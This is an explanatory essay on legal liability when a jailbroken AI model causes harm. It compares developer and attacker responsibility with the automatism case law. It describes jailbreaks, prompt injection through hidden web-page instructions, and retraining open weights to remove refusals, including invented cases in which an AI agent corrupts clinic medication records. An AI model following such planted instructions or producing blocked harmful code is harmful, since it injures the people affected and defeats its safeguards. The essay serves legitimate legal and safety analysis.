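# Who is responsible when a jailbroken AI model causes harm: the developer or the attacker?

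## What is a jailbreak, and who could answer for the harm it causes?

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model produce material that its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks are text typed into a chatbot, and the blocked material ranges from hate speech to malicious software and advice on weapons. If an attacker uses this material to hurt someone, the victim may want compensation from the company that built the model as well as from the attacker, who may have no money or be impossible to find. If the company argues that an outsider bypassed its safeguards, the victim can respond that the company's own model wrote the harmful text.

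### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model learns to refuse requests late in its development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides that development into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it predicts well what comes next. The result is a base model. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that a base model generally won't decline a question, because its training has taught it only to continue text plausibly. It has also learned from some dangerous material, because nobody can vet that much text by hand.

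In post-training, the developer then shows the base model between a few thousand and a few million sample instructions with good answers, and the model becomes much better at doing what users ask. Henderson and colleagues note that it also becomes better at following harmful requests, so the developer trains it to refuse some of them. Human raters score the model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they approve of. In adversarial training, the developer's staff write attacks and train the model to withstand them. They need examples of a failure before they can train against it, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe a game of cat and mouse between developers who patch gaps and attackers who look for new ones.

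The order of these steps matters for liability because the model acquires the knowledge first, and training it to refuse doesn't remove that knowledge. Developers have also tried to remove the knowledge by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training to suppress a dangerous ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and unlearning has proved hard to do robustly. Most models therefore still have the dangerous ability when they refuse to use it.

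A developer that runs the model on its own computers can add protection such as a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it rates as dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its biology classifier written rules for telling blocked content from allowed content. It deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this means that an attacker who gets slightly past the line between allowed and blocked requests will reach only low-risk material. It also means that honest users have some harmless requests refused.

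Access limits restrict who may use a model at all. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 soon led the US government to put both under export controls for eighteen days. Finally, the developer can review past use for signs of abuse and close the accounts responsible, which is called monitoring. The term "safeguards" covers all these measures, from refusal training to account bans.

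Developers use several layers of safeguards because each one can be bypassed. In tests described in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and altered weights

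Someone who jailbreaks a model changes only its input. The weights stay the same, so the next user gets the same model. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour. Anthropic is most concerned about the universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful outputs.

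In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read while it works for somebody else. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the mechanism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has put invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it. A database can keep commands separate from data, so that nothing in the data runs as a command, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The applicant's instruction is in that stream alongside the recruiter's. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and advises designers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

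The main difference from a jailbreak, for questions of blame, is that a jailbreaker is the user, whereas in the CV example the user is an innocent recruiter and the attacker may never have had access to the system. The output also need not be a forbidden kind. Approving a candidate or sending an email is ordinary work for a model, but it is harmful here because the wrong person asked for it.

An attacker needs a copy of the model to alter its weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models have large benefits for research and for users who could never afford to train their own. But anyone with the weights can also train the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The developer's classifiers and monitoring do not cover a copy on someone else's computer, and the developer cannot recall a published file. It can, however, try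 the attack itself before release. Bengio and colleagues mention that OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the maliciously retrained versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. They call it "unclear" who should answer for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause it.

### The parties

The developer trains the model and decides how to safeguard and release it. A deployer builds the model into a product, as when a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. One company can be both. Law professor Mark Lemley told the news outlet GZERO, in a comment Stanford Law School reproduced, that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may then have a claim against the company that trained the model, though much depends on whether and how the deployer retrained it.

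The attacker is whoever deliberately crafts the input or alters the weights. An innocent user may also be involved, whose AI system caused the harm even though their instructions were harmless.

The model itself cannot be a defendant because, as Henderson and colleagues put it, it "isn't a person, doesn't have money, and can't be sued". They expect courts to treat the company that runs the system as having produced the output, because it chose to deploy such a system. They also note a line of American copyright decisions that point the other way, in which judges held that when software responds automatically to a request, the person who made the request acted, not the operator.

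### Crime, negligence and strict liability

The same act can lead to both a criminal case and a civil case. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, seeks punishment and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Serious crimes usually also require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. In a civil case, the injured person sues, normally for money, and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

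An attacker who uses a model to injure someone has usually committed a crime. Developers are harder to prosecute, because their staff usually neither want the crime nor know that it is coming. An injured person who sues the developer for aiding the attacker faces the same difficulty. Henderson and colleagues discuss *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which an American court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to assist criminals. An AI developer is unlikely to concede that, and Henderson and colleagues think that a general awareness that a model gives dangerous advice would probably not be enough.

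Negligence asks for less. It is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and the claimant must prove four elements:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken.
- Causation: the breach led to the harm. Ordinarily this means that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection is not too remote.
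- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Bodily injury qualifies easily, purely financial loss often does not.

With a jailbroken model, breach would normally mean that the safeguards were weaker than a reasonable developer's would have been. Causation is difficult to prove, because the claimant must show both that the attacker needed the model and that better safeguards would have stopped this particular attack. If a search engine would have served equally well, the model gave no uplift (the usual word for what a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's other tools), and the claim is weak. The second point is hard to establish because every safeguard lets some attacks through.

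Under strict liability, a claimant must prove causation and damage but not carelessness. Many legal systems apply it to defective products and to some unusually dangerous activities. It could make a developer pay for harm from a jailbreak that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. But where the rule covers only defective products, the claimant must first prove a defect, which tends to involve arguing about whether the design was reasonable.

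American claimants face further hurdles. The First Amendment protects much speech, and Henderson and colleagues found that courts usually require more than ordinary negligence when speech led to a death. Section 230, a federal statute, shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. Henderson and colleagues doubt that it covers new text a model composes, and they argue against a blanket immunity.

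### Four test cases

The four cases below are invented. In each, the person hurt is V, a patient at a small clinic who has never used an AI model and has no contract with anyone who makes or sells one. An attack corrupts the clinic's medication records, and V receives the wrong dose and is permanently injured. In every case, the clinic took ordinary care, and the attack would have failed without the model's output. The cases differ only in how that output was obtained.

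**Rephrased request.** A user asks a chatbot for code to break into the clinic's records, and the chatbot refuses. The user then rewords the request in a way that has been circulating on public forums for months, and the chatbot supplies the code.

In the **searched-for attack**, a skilled attacker wants the same code from a chatbot whose developer has blocked every publicly known jailbreak. The attacker spends weeks running software that generates and tests inputs until one works. Nobody has seen an input like it before.

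**Planted instruction.** An administrator at the clinic asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, to compare suppliers' prices. A software firm built the agent on the developer's model and connected it to the clinic's database. One web page the agent reads contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and changes the clinic's records.

**Altered weights.** A developer trains a model to refuse such requests and publishes its weights. Someone downloads them, trains the model to stop refusing, and gets the code from the altered copy.

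| Case | Attacker's contact with the model | Safeguards in place at the time | Whom V might sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | Types into the developer's service | The developer's full set | Attacker, developer |
| Searched-for attack | Sends many inputs to the developer's service | The developer's full set | Attacker, developer |
| Planted instruction | None; writes a web page | The model's training, plus whatever limits the deployer set | Attacker, deployer, developer, perhaps the clinic |
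| Altered weights | Complete control of a copy | None that the attacker cannot remove | Attacker, developer |

A rephrased request and an attack found through a long search can produce the same code from the same kind of chatbot, but they sit at opposite ends of the "discoverability" measure in Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks. A technique that is already public gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. This difference seems relevant to what a reasonable developer should have prevented. The difficulty of finding an attack does not count entirely in the developer's favour, though, because weeks of failed attempts leave traces that monitoring might have caught.

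The deployer's choices are especially relevant in the case of the planted instruction. David C recommends a simple rule that other engineers worked out: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent built that way could not have accessed the records while reading a stranger's web page.

In every case, V will argue that the harmful code or command came from the model, whose weights the developer trained. The developer will reply that the model would not have produced it without the attack. Peter Henderson and colleagues set out the developer's argument in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). The developer could argue that the attacker broke the causal link to the harm by repurposing the system through elaborate prompting or retraining. Henderson and colleagues think a court might accept this,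 and would be more likely to do so the more the attacker had modified the system. They add that a claimant in negligence can still argue that the developer should have taken better precautions against manipulation. On their reasoning, the developer's defence is probably strongest when the attacker altered the weights and weakest when the attacker rephrased the request.

Knowing whether a harmful output came from the model or from the attack may not settle who pays for the harm. A warehouse keeper who leaves the door unlocked may have to compensate the owner of stolen goods, although the thief came from outside. Conversely, a developer might escape liability for an output that its model was always disposed to give, if no reasonable test would have revealed it. Criminal courts have long dealt with a similar question about the source of an act when the accused pleads automatism, the defence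 that the body acted without conscious control.

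## How do courts tell an internal cause from an external one?

In *Bratty v. Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (1961), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Denning described two forms of automatism. One is movement without control by the mind, such as a spasm or a reflex. The other is an act by someone who is not conscious of what they are doing, for example because of concussion. A stock example of automatism is a driver who swerves into a pedestrian because a swarm of bees has got into the car.

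The defence is narrow. Denning ruled out people who merely cannot remember the act, people who knew what they were doing but could not resist the impulse, and people who did not foresee the result. The loss of control generally has to be total as well. According to the Law Commission's *Insanity and Automatism* (2012), the decisions are not entirely consistent on this, but the recent ones overwhelmingly support the strict view. (The Commission is the public body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales.)

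Even an accused who meets all these conditions may not walk free, because it also matters what took the control away.

### What depends on the cause

If something outside the accused, such as a blow to the head, caused the loss of control, the accused can plead automatism. If the cause was a malfunction of the accused's own mind or body, English judges treat the plea as insanity.

The rules on insanity date from 1843, when a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten, who had killed the Prime Minister's secretary after mistaking him for the Prime Minister. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that the accused must prove a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind", so serious that the accused did not know what they were doing or did not know that it was wrong. A person who acts unconsciously does not know what they are doing, so the argument in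 automatism cases is nearly always about whether the cause was a "disease of the mind". Courts have come to decide this by asking whether the cause was internal.

The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability* (2013), a summary of its proposals on both defences, sets out the consequences:

| | External cause | Internal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Automatism | Insanity, also known as insane automatism |
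| Proof | Once there is enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove it | The accused must prove it on the balance of probabilities |
| Verdict in the Crown Court | Not guilty | Not guilty by reason of insanity |
| Court's powers afterwards | None | Absolute discharge, supervision for up to two years, or detention in hospital |

Until 1991 an insanity verdict meant indefinite detention in a mental hospital, so defendants had good reason to avoid it. Several defendants in the cases below pleaded guilty as soon as the trial judge ruled that insanity was their only defence, and then appealed against the ruling. The verdict is still rare. In 2013 the Law Commission estimated that around thirty insanity pleas succeeded in the Crown Court each year.

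### Hardened arteries and a suspected tumour

Two English trials in the 1950s had opposite results on similar facts. In 1955 a devoted father named Charlson hit his ten-year-old son on the head with a hammer and threw him into a river, for no reason anyone could discover. There was evidence that Charlson might have a brain tumour, which could have caused violence he couldn't control. The judge told the jury to acquit him if he had acted as an automaton, and they did.

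Two years later an elderly man named Kemp stood trial for an equally motiveless hammer attack on his wife. His arteries had hardened, blood had congested in his brain, and the medical experts agreed that he had temporarily lost consciousness. His lawyers compared this to concussion and argued that a bodily illness became a disease of the mind only once it had destroyed brain cells. Mr Justice Devlin disagreed, saying that the law was concerned with the mind, meaning the faculties of reason, memory and understanding, and that the condition of the brain was irrelevant. It made no difference whether an illness was physical or mental in origin, or whether it was curable. The jury found Kemp "guilty but insane", then the wording of the insanity verdict.

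In *Bratty* the House of Lords preferred the approach in Kemp's case. George Bratty had strangled eighteen-year-old Josephine Fitzsimmons, and he told the police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. The only explanation his doctors could offer was that he might have had psychomotor epilepsy. The trial judge let the jury consider insanity but not automatism, and they rejected insanity and convicted him. The Lords upheld the conviction. They held that if the only suggested cause of an unconscious act is a disease of the mind, a jury that rejects insanity cannot go on to consider automatism.

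Denning also said that the judge in Charlson was wrong to assume that a brain tumour or epilepsy was not a disease of the mind. He considered any mental disorder that has shown itself in violence and is "prone to recur" to be a disease of the mind. He was also wary of false claims, and said that an accused who says "I had a blackout" will rarely get the defence before a jury without medical evidence of its cause.

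### Insulin taken and insulin missed

The Court of Appeal said more about external causes in *R v Quick* (1973). Quick, a diabetic nurse, was accused of assaulting a patient. On the morning of the assault he had taken his prescribed insulin, then drunk alcohol and eaten little. He said he remembered nothing of the attack, and medical evidence suggested hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar. The trial judge ruled that this amounted to insanity, and Quick then pleaded guilty.

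The Court of Appeal quashed Quick's conviction. It held that any malfunction of his mind had come from the insulin and not from his diabetes, so the jury should have had the chance to consider automatism. The judges distinguished disease from the temporary effect of something applied to the body from outside, such as violence, drugs, anaesthetics, alcohol or hypnosis.

The accused in *R v Hennessy* (1989) was also diabetic, but he had not taken his insulin for several days when the police caught him driving a stolen car. He too said that he had no memory of it. His blood sugar would have been too high, whereas Quick's was too low. This time the Court of Appeal held that the diabetes itself had caused his condition, so insanity was the only defence open to him. Hennessy argued that his stress and anxiety, after his wife had just left him, were external factors that had contributed. The judges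 replied that such states of mind are neither novel nor accidental and are liable to recur.

The two decisions are hard to defend together because they lead to different outcomes for people who have the same illness and need the same treatment. As the Law Commission points out, the law treats a diabetic as insane if they miss an injection through no fault of their own and commit a crime in the resulting state, while a diabetic who injects as prescribed and loses control goes free.

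Quick's own case does not clearly belong on the external side. His blood sugar fell because he had taken insulin and then eaten too little, and the Law Commission lists lack of food among the internal factors. A court that focused on the lack of food could have treated the cause as internal. The two defences also require different degrees of incapacity. A diabetic who keeps some control over their movements can still plead insanity if the cause was high blood sugar, but cannot plead automatism if it was low blood sugar.

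### Epilepsy and sleepwalking

Sullivan kicked a man during an epileptic seizure and argued that the jury should have been able to consider automatism. The House of Lords rejected his appeal in 1983. According to the Law Commission, Lord Diplock held that it did not matter whether the impairment had an organic cause or was permanent, as long as it existed at the time of the act. The Lords accepted that it was regrettable to label an epileptic insane.

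In *Bratty*, Denning used sleepwalking as an example of automatism. *Sleepwalking and Insanity under the M'Naghten Rules* (1991), a law journal note, reports that leading commentators had long relied on such remarks by senior judges to place sleepwalkers outside the insanity rules. The Court of Appeal applied those rules to sleepwalking in *R v Burgess* (1991). Burgess had committed a violent assault, and medical evidence supported his claim that he had been sleepwalking. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that sleep is normal but said that violence during sleep is not. The court found an internal disorder, "albeit transitory", and upheld the insanity verdict.

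### Drugs in a can of lager

The clearest case of an external cause is *Ross v. HM Advocate* (1991), decided by Scotland's High Court of Justiciary. The accused had been drinking a can of lager to which someone had secretly added LSD and five or six tablets of temazepam, a tranquilliser. About half an hour later he began to scream and lash out with a knife, and he severely injured several strangers. His lawyers argued that the drugs had left him unable to form a guilty state of mind.

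The trial judge followed a 1963 Scottish decision, which had treated any mental condition short of insanity as a reason for a lighter sentence but never for acquittal. Nobody had suggested that Ross was insane, and the jury convicted him. Five appeal judges overruled the earlier decision on this point and quashed the convictions. They reasoned that the prosecution must always prove a guilty state of mind, and that someone in Ross's condition could not have had one.

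The judges allowed the defence only if the cause was external, the accused had neither brought it on himself nor been able to foresee it, and its effect was a "total alienation of reason". Jenifer Ross (2010), in *A Long Motor Run on a Dark Night*, describes the external cause as a key requirement of the Scottish defence. She notes that the judges revived a 1926 decision, which they understood to concern a man whom car exhaust fumes had put into a dissociated state.

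An accused is not excused merely because somebody else supplied the drug. In *Cardle v Mulrainey* (1992), the Scottish court explained that many outside influences weaken self-control without destroying reason, and compared them to provocation, which may mitigate an offence but does not excuse it. English law is similar. In Kingston's case (1994), the House of Lords held that an accused who was drugged by another person is still guilty if he formed the intention that the crime requires.

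### The risk of recurrence

Authorship can explain why automatism is a defence, but not why courts distinguish internal causes from external ones. In a passage that the Law Commission quotes, the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth writes that the defence is "more a denial of authorship" than a denial of fault. On this view, the event happened to the accused and was not the accused's act. That explains why Ross should go free, but it would apply just as well to Kemp or Sullivan, who had no more control over their bodies than Ross did.

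The distinction comes from a concern for public safety. Denning said that acquitting a person with a recurrent disease of the mind would leave them "at large to do it again". In Sullivan's case, Diplock said the insanity legislation was meant to protect society against a repetition of the dangerous conduct. The reasoning is that a stone through the windscreen is probably a single event, whereas an illness stays with the person. An insanity verdict gives the court some power over that person, which an acquittal does not. *An International Comparison and Review of Self-Induced Intoxication Causing Automatism* concludes that courts outside England, too, grant outright acquittals only where they see no evidence of continuing danger.

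The location of the cause is only a rough guide to that danger. Burgess received the insanity verdict despite evidence that he was very unlikely to be violent in his sleep again, while a diabetic in Quick's position goes on injecting insulin and could easily miss another meal. In *Burgess* the Court of Appeal tried to fit recurrence into the test by saying that a danger of repetition may be an added reason for finding a disease of the mind, but that its absence is no reason against finding one. The risk of recurrence is the main justification for the English rule, but an accused whose condition is internal cannot avoid the insanity verdict by showing that the risk is low.

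### Ordinary stress and extraordinary shocks

Some people lose awareness of what they are doing after a purely psychological shock. The trigger is an outside event, but it acts through the person's own mind, and most people go through upsetting events without becoming violent. In *Rabey v. The Queen* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether the cause was internal or external when a man attacked a young woman after she rejected him. According to the Law Commission, the court held that "the ordinary stresses and disappointments of life" are not external causes. If an ordinary disappointment sends somebody into a dissociative state, the cause must lie in that person.

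An English trial judge applied the same reasoning in 1990 and reached the opposite result. T, a woman charged with robbery, argued that a rape three days earlier had put her into a dissociative state. The judge said that rape could have an appalling effect on any young woman, however well balanced, and therefore counted as an external cause. Justice Dickson, dissenting in *Rabey*, had objected to this reasoning because he did not accept that the difference between a sane and an insane reaction could depend on the intensity of the shock.

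A person's reaction to a shock always passes through their mind, so judges can't tell whether the cause of the reaction was internal or external by tracing its physical route. They have to ask how other people would have reacted to the same event.

The High Court of Australia set out a test for this in *R v Falconer* (1990). Mary Falconer had shot her estranged and violent husband, and said she remembered nothing of the shooting. The court distinguished a sound mind's reaction to an extraordinary event from an unsound mind's reaction. Three of the seven judges added that, to count as a sound mind's reaction, the mental state must be temporary and not prone to recur, and the shock must be one that an ordinary person would probably not have withstood either.

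Canadian judges then looked beyond whether the cause was internal. In *R v Parks* (1992), a man drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law, apparently while asleep. Experts testified that sleepwalking was not a mental illness and that a second violent episode was very unlikely. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal, a year after the English court had declared Burgess insane. Justice La Forest regarded the internal cause and the continuing danger as aids to what was ultimately a policy decision, and thought that neither could settle every case.

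*R v Stone* (1999) made this the general approach in Canada. Stone had stabbed his wife 47 times after what he described as a stream of insults, and said a "whoosh" had swept over him. By five votes to four, the court held that the jury had rightly considered only the mental disorder version of the defence. Under the majority's approach, a judge compares the accused with a normal person in the same circumstances, weighs the danger of repetition, and may also consider other policy matters, such as how an acquittal would affect public confidence in the courts. This approach is more flexible but less predictable than the English test.

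### Causes that work together

Often an outside factor acts on a weakness that was already there. *R v Roach* (2001) concerned a catering worker who stabbed a colleague with a serrated knife and said he could not remember doing it. Two defence psychiatrists blamed a personality disorder combined with prescribed medicines, fatigue and alcohol, and called the result "insane automatism". The prosecution's psychiatrist thought Roach had simply lost his temper.

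The trial judge let the jury consider only the insanity version of automatism, which Roach had to prove, and they convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, with some reluctance because it thought the case against him was strong. It held that when external factors act on an underlying condition that would not have produced automatism by itself, the jury must be able to consider an outright acquittal, and the prosecution must disprove the defence.

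This ruling is the most relevant one for a jailbroken model, where an outside input also acts on something already present, but it is not securely established. The judges in *Roach* drew on *R v Burns* (1974), a case about drink, drugs and existing brain damage, which the Law Commission considers impossible to reconcile with later decisions.

### Prior fault

An accused who was incapacitated at the moment of the crime may still be to blame for becoming incapacitated. Quick had drunk alcohol and eaten little after his injection, and the Court of Appeal used his case to limit the defence. It said that a self-induced incapacity "will not excuse", nor will one that the accused could reasonably have foreseen as a result of doing or failing to do something. Its examples were drinking against medical advice while on certain drugs, and skipping regular meals while taking insulin.

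Read literally, that would deny the defence to anyone who had been careless. The Court of Appeal was more lenient in *R v Bailey* (1983). Bailey, a diabetic, had taken insulin without eating when he visited his former partner's new companion. He said he felt unwell and asked for sugar and water, and about ten minutes later he struck the other man with an iron bar. The court held that the jury should have been able to consider automatism, because there was no evidence that Bailey knew he might lose control. It said that the danger of missing food after insulin was not common knowledge, even among diabetics. It still upheld his conviction, because there was so little evidence that he had actually lost control.

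The Law Commission sets out the resulting rules. For a crime that requires intention, such as murder, even a self-induced loss of control can lead to acquittal, because the prosecution cannot prove intention. For a crime that requires only recklessness, the accused loses the defence if they realised that they might lose control and took the risk. Courts presume that everyone knows what alcohol and dangerous drugs can do, so people who take them cannot argue that they were unaware of the effects.

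*R v Hardie* (1984) shows a limit to that presumption. After his partner told him to leave their flat, Hardie took several of her Valium tablets to calm himself and later set fire to a wardrobe. The trial judge treated the effects of the Valium like drunkenness. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because Valium is a sedative, and people do not generally expect a sedative to make them aggressive or reckless. It held that the jury should have decided whether taking the Valium was reckless.

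The standard suggested by the remark in *Quick* is what the accused could reasonably have foreseen, while the standard in *Bailey* is what the accused actually knew, at least where the danger is not well known. The *Quick* standard is closer to how courts judge foreseeability in negligence. Under either standard, the accused is at fault for an earlier decision, made while still in control. The Law Commission gives the example of a driver with a sleep disorder who feels the warning signs and could pull over, but keeps driving, falls asleep and crashes.

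### Criticism and proposed reform

Few people defend the internal-external test. Lord Justice Davis, an appeal judge, told the Law Commission that the distinction was "illogical, little short of a disgrace and should be abolished". The Commission agreed that the test leads to strange results, and thought it distracts from the important question of whether the accused had the capacity to avoid committing the crime. Many conditions also have both kinds of cause. For instance, a person prone to sleepwalking may do it on a particular night because something disturbed their sleep.

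The Commission provisionally proposed replacing the insanity defence with a verdict of "not criminally responsible by reason of a recognised medical condition". The accused would have to have completely lost the capacity to form a rational judgment about what they were doing, to understand that it was wrong, or to control their body. Anyone who culpably caused that loss could not use the defence. Physical and mental conditions would count equally, and courts would keep their powers to order supervision or treatment.

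Under this scheme the two diabetics would receive the same verdict, because someone who missed an injection for a good reason and someone who reacted unexpectedly to a properly taken dose would both rely on a medical condition. So would a sleepwalker or someone with epilepsy, without being labelled insane. People with no relevant condition, such as a driver who swerves when a stone breaks the windscreen, would still go free under a narrower defence of automatism. Someone in Ross's position presumably would too.

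The cause of the incapacity would therefore still matter, because it would determine whether the court could make any order afterwards. The Commission would base the distinction on whether the cause is a medical condition rather than whether it is inside the body, which is easier to justify as a way of protecting the public. Parties would no doubt dispute which conditions qualify. The Commission excluded acute intoxication and personality disorders marked mainly by aggressive or irresponsible behaviour.

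Parliament has not enacted the scheme. Lawyers and doctors told the Commission that the criticisms were justified, but that they worked around the technicalities in practice and that the rules on fitness to stand trial were more urgent. The Commission turned to those rules instead. It has since included the insanity defence in its fourteenth programme of law reform. The new project's web page, *The defence of insanity*, still describes the case law as incoherent and gives no starting date beyond "as soon as resources allow".

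## Does the automatism test fit a jailbroken model?

Most writers on automatism and AI have asked whether a machine could use the defence if it were prosecuted. Much of this discussion goes back to the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who thinks that existing criminal law could apply to AI systems themselves. Kingston reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) that Hallevy asked whether a malfunctioning program could claim something like insanity, and whether a program affected by a virus could claim something like coercion or intoxication. This is close to the internal-external distinction, since a malfunction arises inside the program and a virus comes from outside. Hallevy's chapter on defences, *Negative Fault Elements and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cites both *Bratty* and *Quick*.

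In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a review of one of Hallevy's books, Charney objected that the AI of the time had nothing like the awareness and volition that Hallevy's argument needs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) suggests that agents that learn by trial and error, without building a model of their surroundings, perhaps cannot act intentionally if they display automatism.

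The discussion so far treats the machine as the accused. Nobody seems to have applied the internal-external test to a developer whose model an outsider has jailbroken, so the mapping below is an analogy from the criminal cases, not a rule that any court has adopted.

### Who stands for the accused

In an automatism case, the person who struck the blow is also the person who lost control and the defendant. With a jailbroken model, these roles are separate. The model produces the harmful output, the safeguards are supposed to restrain it, and the developer is the party V can sue.

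The model can't take the place of the accused, because nobody can sue or punish it. The developer's staff are a poor match too, because they were conscious throughout. The most workable comparison treats the model as the developer's body and the safeguards as the developer's control over it. Henderson and colleagues give this some support, since they expect courts to treat the company that runs a system as having produced its output. The comparison fits a hosted chatbot, but it fits a downloaded copy of the weights much less well because the developer doesn't run the copy.

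### What counts as losing control

Courts generally require a total loss of control, and a jailbroken model rarely loses that much. When the chatbot in the rephrased request writes code to break into the clinic's records, it still interprets the request correctly and produces a working program, but it doesn't refuse. This looks more like a person who has lost their inhibitions, and Denning expressly excluded people who knew what they were doing but could not resist an impulse. On this reading, most jailbreaks fail the test whatever their cause.

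The answer is different if the control that matters is the developer's. A developer that hosts the model still has a good deal of control after the model fails to refuse, because it can block the output with a classifier, notice repeated attempts and close the account. Once a stranger has downloaded the weights, the developer has no control. Of the four test cases, only the one with altered weights involves a total loss of control, and the developer gave up that control deliberately by publishing the weights.

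### Causes inside and outside the model

The attacker's input is the obvious candidate for an external cause. The candidate for an internal cause is a disposition that training left in the weights, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not they ever arise. The criminal cases offer three ways of choosing between them:

- **Origin.** *Quick* asked whether something had acted on the body from outside. Every jailbreak meets this condition.
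- **Ordinary reaction.** *Rabey* and *Falconer* asked how a normal person would have responded to the same event. For a model, the question becomes whether a comparable and carefully made model would have produced the same output from the same input.
- **Recurrence.** Denning asked whether the trouble was likely to come back. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the same input will often work again until the developer blocks it.

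Prior fault is the easiest part of the test to apply, because the developer is fully in control when it makes decisions about training, testing and release. A developer that knows of a working jailbreak and does not change the service resembles a diabetic who skips a meal despite earlier warning signs. A developer that tested thoroughly and found no jailbreak is closer to Bailey, who may not have known that he could lose control.

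### The four test cases

| Case | Would a comparable model have given way? | Could it happen again? | Possible prior fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | Probably not, if other developers had blocked the technique | Yes, with any user | The developer left a public technique unblocked |
| Searched-for attack | Probably | Yes, until the developer finds and blocks the input | The developer missed weeks of failed attempts |
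| Planted instruction | Probably, because language models share the weakness | Yes, on any web page | The deployer let the agent use the database while it read strangers' pages |
| Altered weights | Yes, after the same retraining | Yes, for as long as the copy exists | The developer published the weights without testing what retraining could do |

The rephrased request counts as an internal cause in both middle columns. A slight rewording is equivalent to what the Canadian court called the ordinary stresses of life, so if it defeats the safeguards, the cause lies mainly in the model.

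The tests lead to different results for the planted instruction. It resembles the drugged lager in *Ross*, because an outsider slipped something into material that the system was going to take in anyway. Other models would probably have followed the instruction too, which suggests an external cause. But the weakness is permanent, so a judge who shared Denning's concern about recurrence would call it internal, as would the three judges in *Falconer* who added recurrence to their test.

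When an attacker has changed a model's weights, the cause is inside that copy of the model by the time it writes the code. A lasting brain injury raises the same problem, because the blow came from outside but the damage is now part of the person. Whether the cause counts as internal or external depends on whether a court looks at where it is or where it came from.

### The developer built the model but did not black out

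Automatism excuses the person whose body acted, but V is suing a company over decisions it made before the attack. If an external cause excuses anything here, it excuses the model, which isn't the defendant. The developer must still answer for how it trained, tested and released the model. An internal cause points to the model's training, but it doesn't prove that the training was careless.

In an English negligence claim for damages, it matters little whether the cause of a defendant's loss of control was internal or external. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an undiagnosed tumour had lowered his blood sugar. Although the cause was internal, the Court of Appeal held that he had not been negligent, because he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that he was unfit to drive.

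Defenders of the analogy can correctly point out that the criminal test also covers conduct before the act, through the rules on prior fault. But the outcome then depends almost entirely on what the developer knew or should have known and what it did about it. A court would consider more or less the same things in negligence, without the automatism test. A developer also cannot always treat an internal cause as the model's own doing, since California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

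### A prompt resembles persuasion more than a blow to the head

A jailbreak looks more like talking someone into a crime, or lying to them about what they are doing, than like a blow to the head that stops the mind from directing the body. The prompt doesn't interrupt the model, which turns it into an output by the same kind of calculation that it uses for a recipe or a poem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot to pretend to be a robber who is helping a thief, a trick that developers have since dealt with. A human persuaded in this way would have no automatism defence.

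In older cases, some defendants accused of computer crime argued successfully that a Trojan, a malicious program hidden on their machine, committed the offence without their knowledge. Kingston describes a British teenager whose lawyer persuaded a jury that this might have happened, although investigators found no trace of the Trojan and the defence said it had erased itself. A jailbroken model differs from a computer infected with a Trojan because it usually receives only a request and writes the harmful program itself, instead of receiving the program ready-made.

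*Quick* contains a good reply to this objection. The Court of Appeal listed hypnosis as an external factor alongside drugs and violence, and hypnosis works through words and the mind. English law therefore does not require physical interference. The relevant distinction seems to be between words that give a person something to weigh up and words that bypass their ability to weigh it.

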